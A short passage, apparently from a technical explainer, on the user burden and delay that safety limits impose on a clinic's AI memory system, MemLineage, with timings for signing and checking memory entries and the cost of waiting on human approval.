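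User burden includes every approval, correction and complaint that a limit requires of people. The clinic can count the prompts its staff see, the minutes they spend on them, and how often a prompt leads to a different action. If staff see many prompts but almost never change anything, the limit is probably using up attention they need for the dangerous cases.

Delay can come from software or from people. Storing a signed entry in MemLineage took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice. Those timings exclude one of MemLineage's methods for weighing influence, which needs an extra language model call for every new memory. Human approval can take hours, and a reminder for a 10:30 appointment is useless if staff don't approve it until 11:00.
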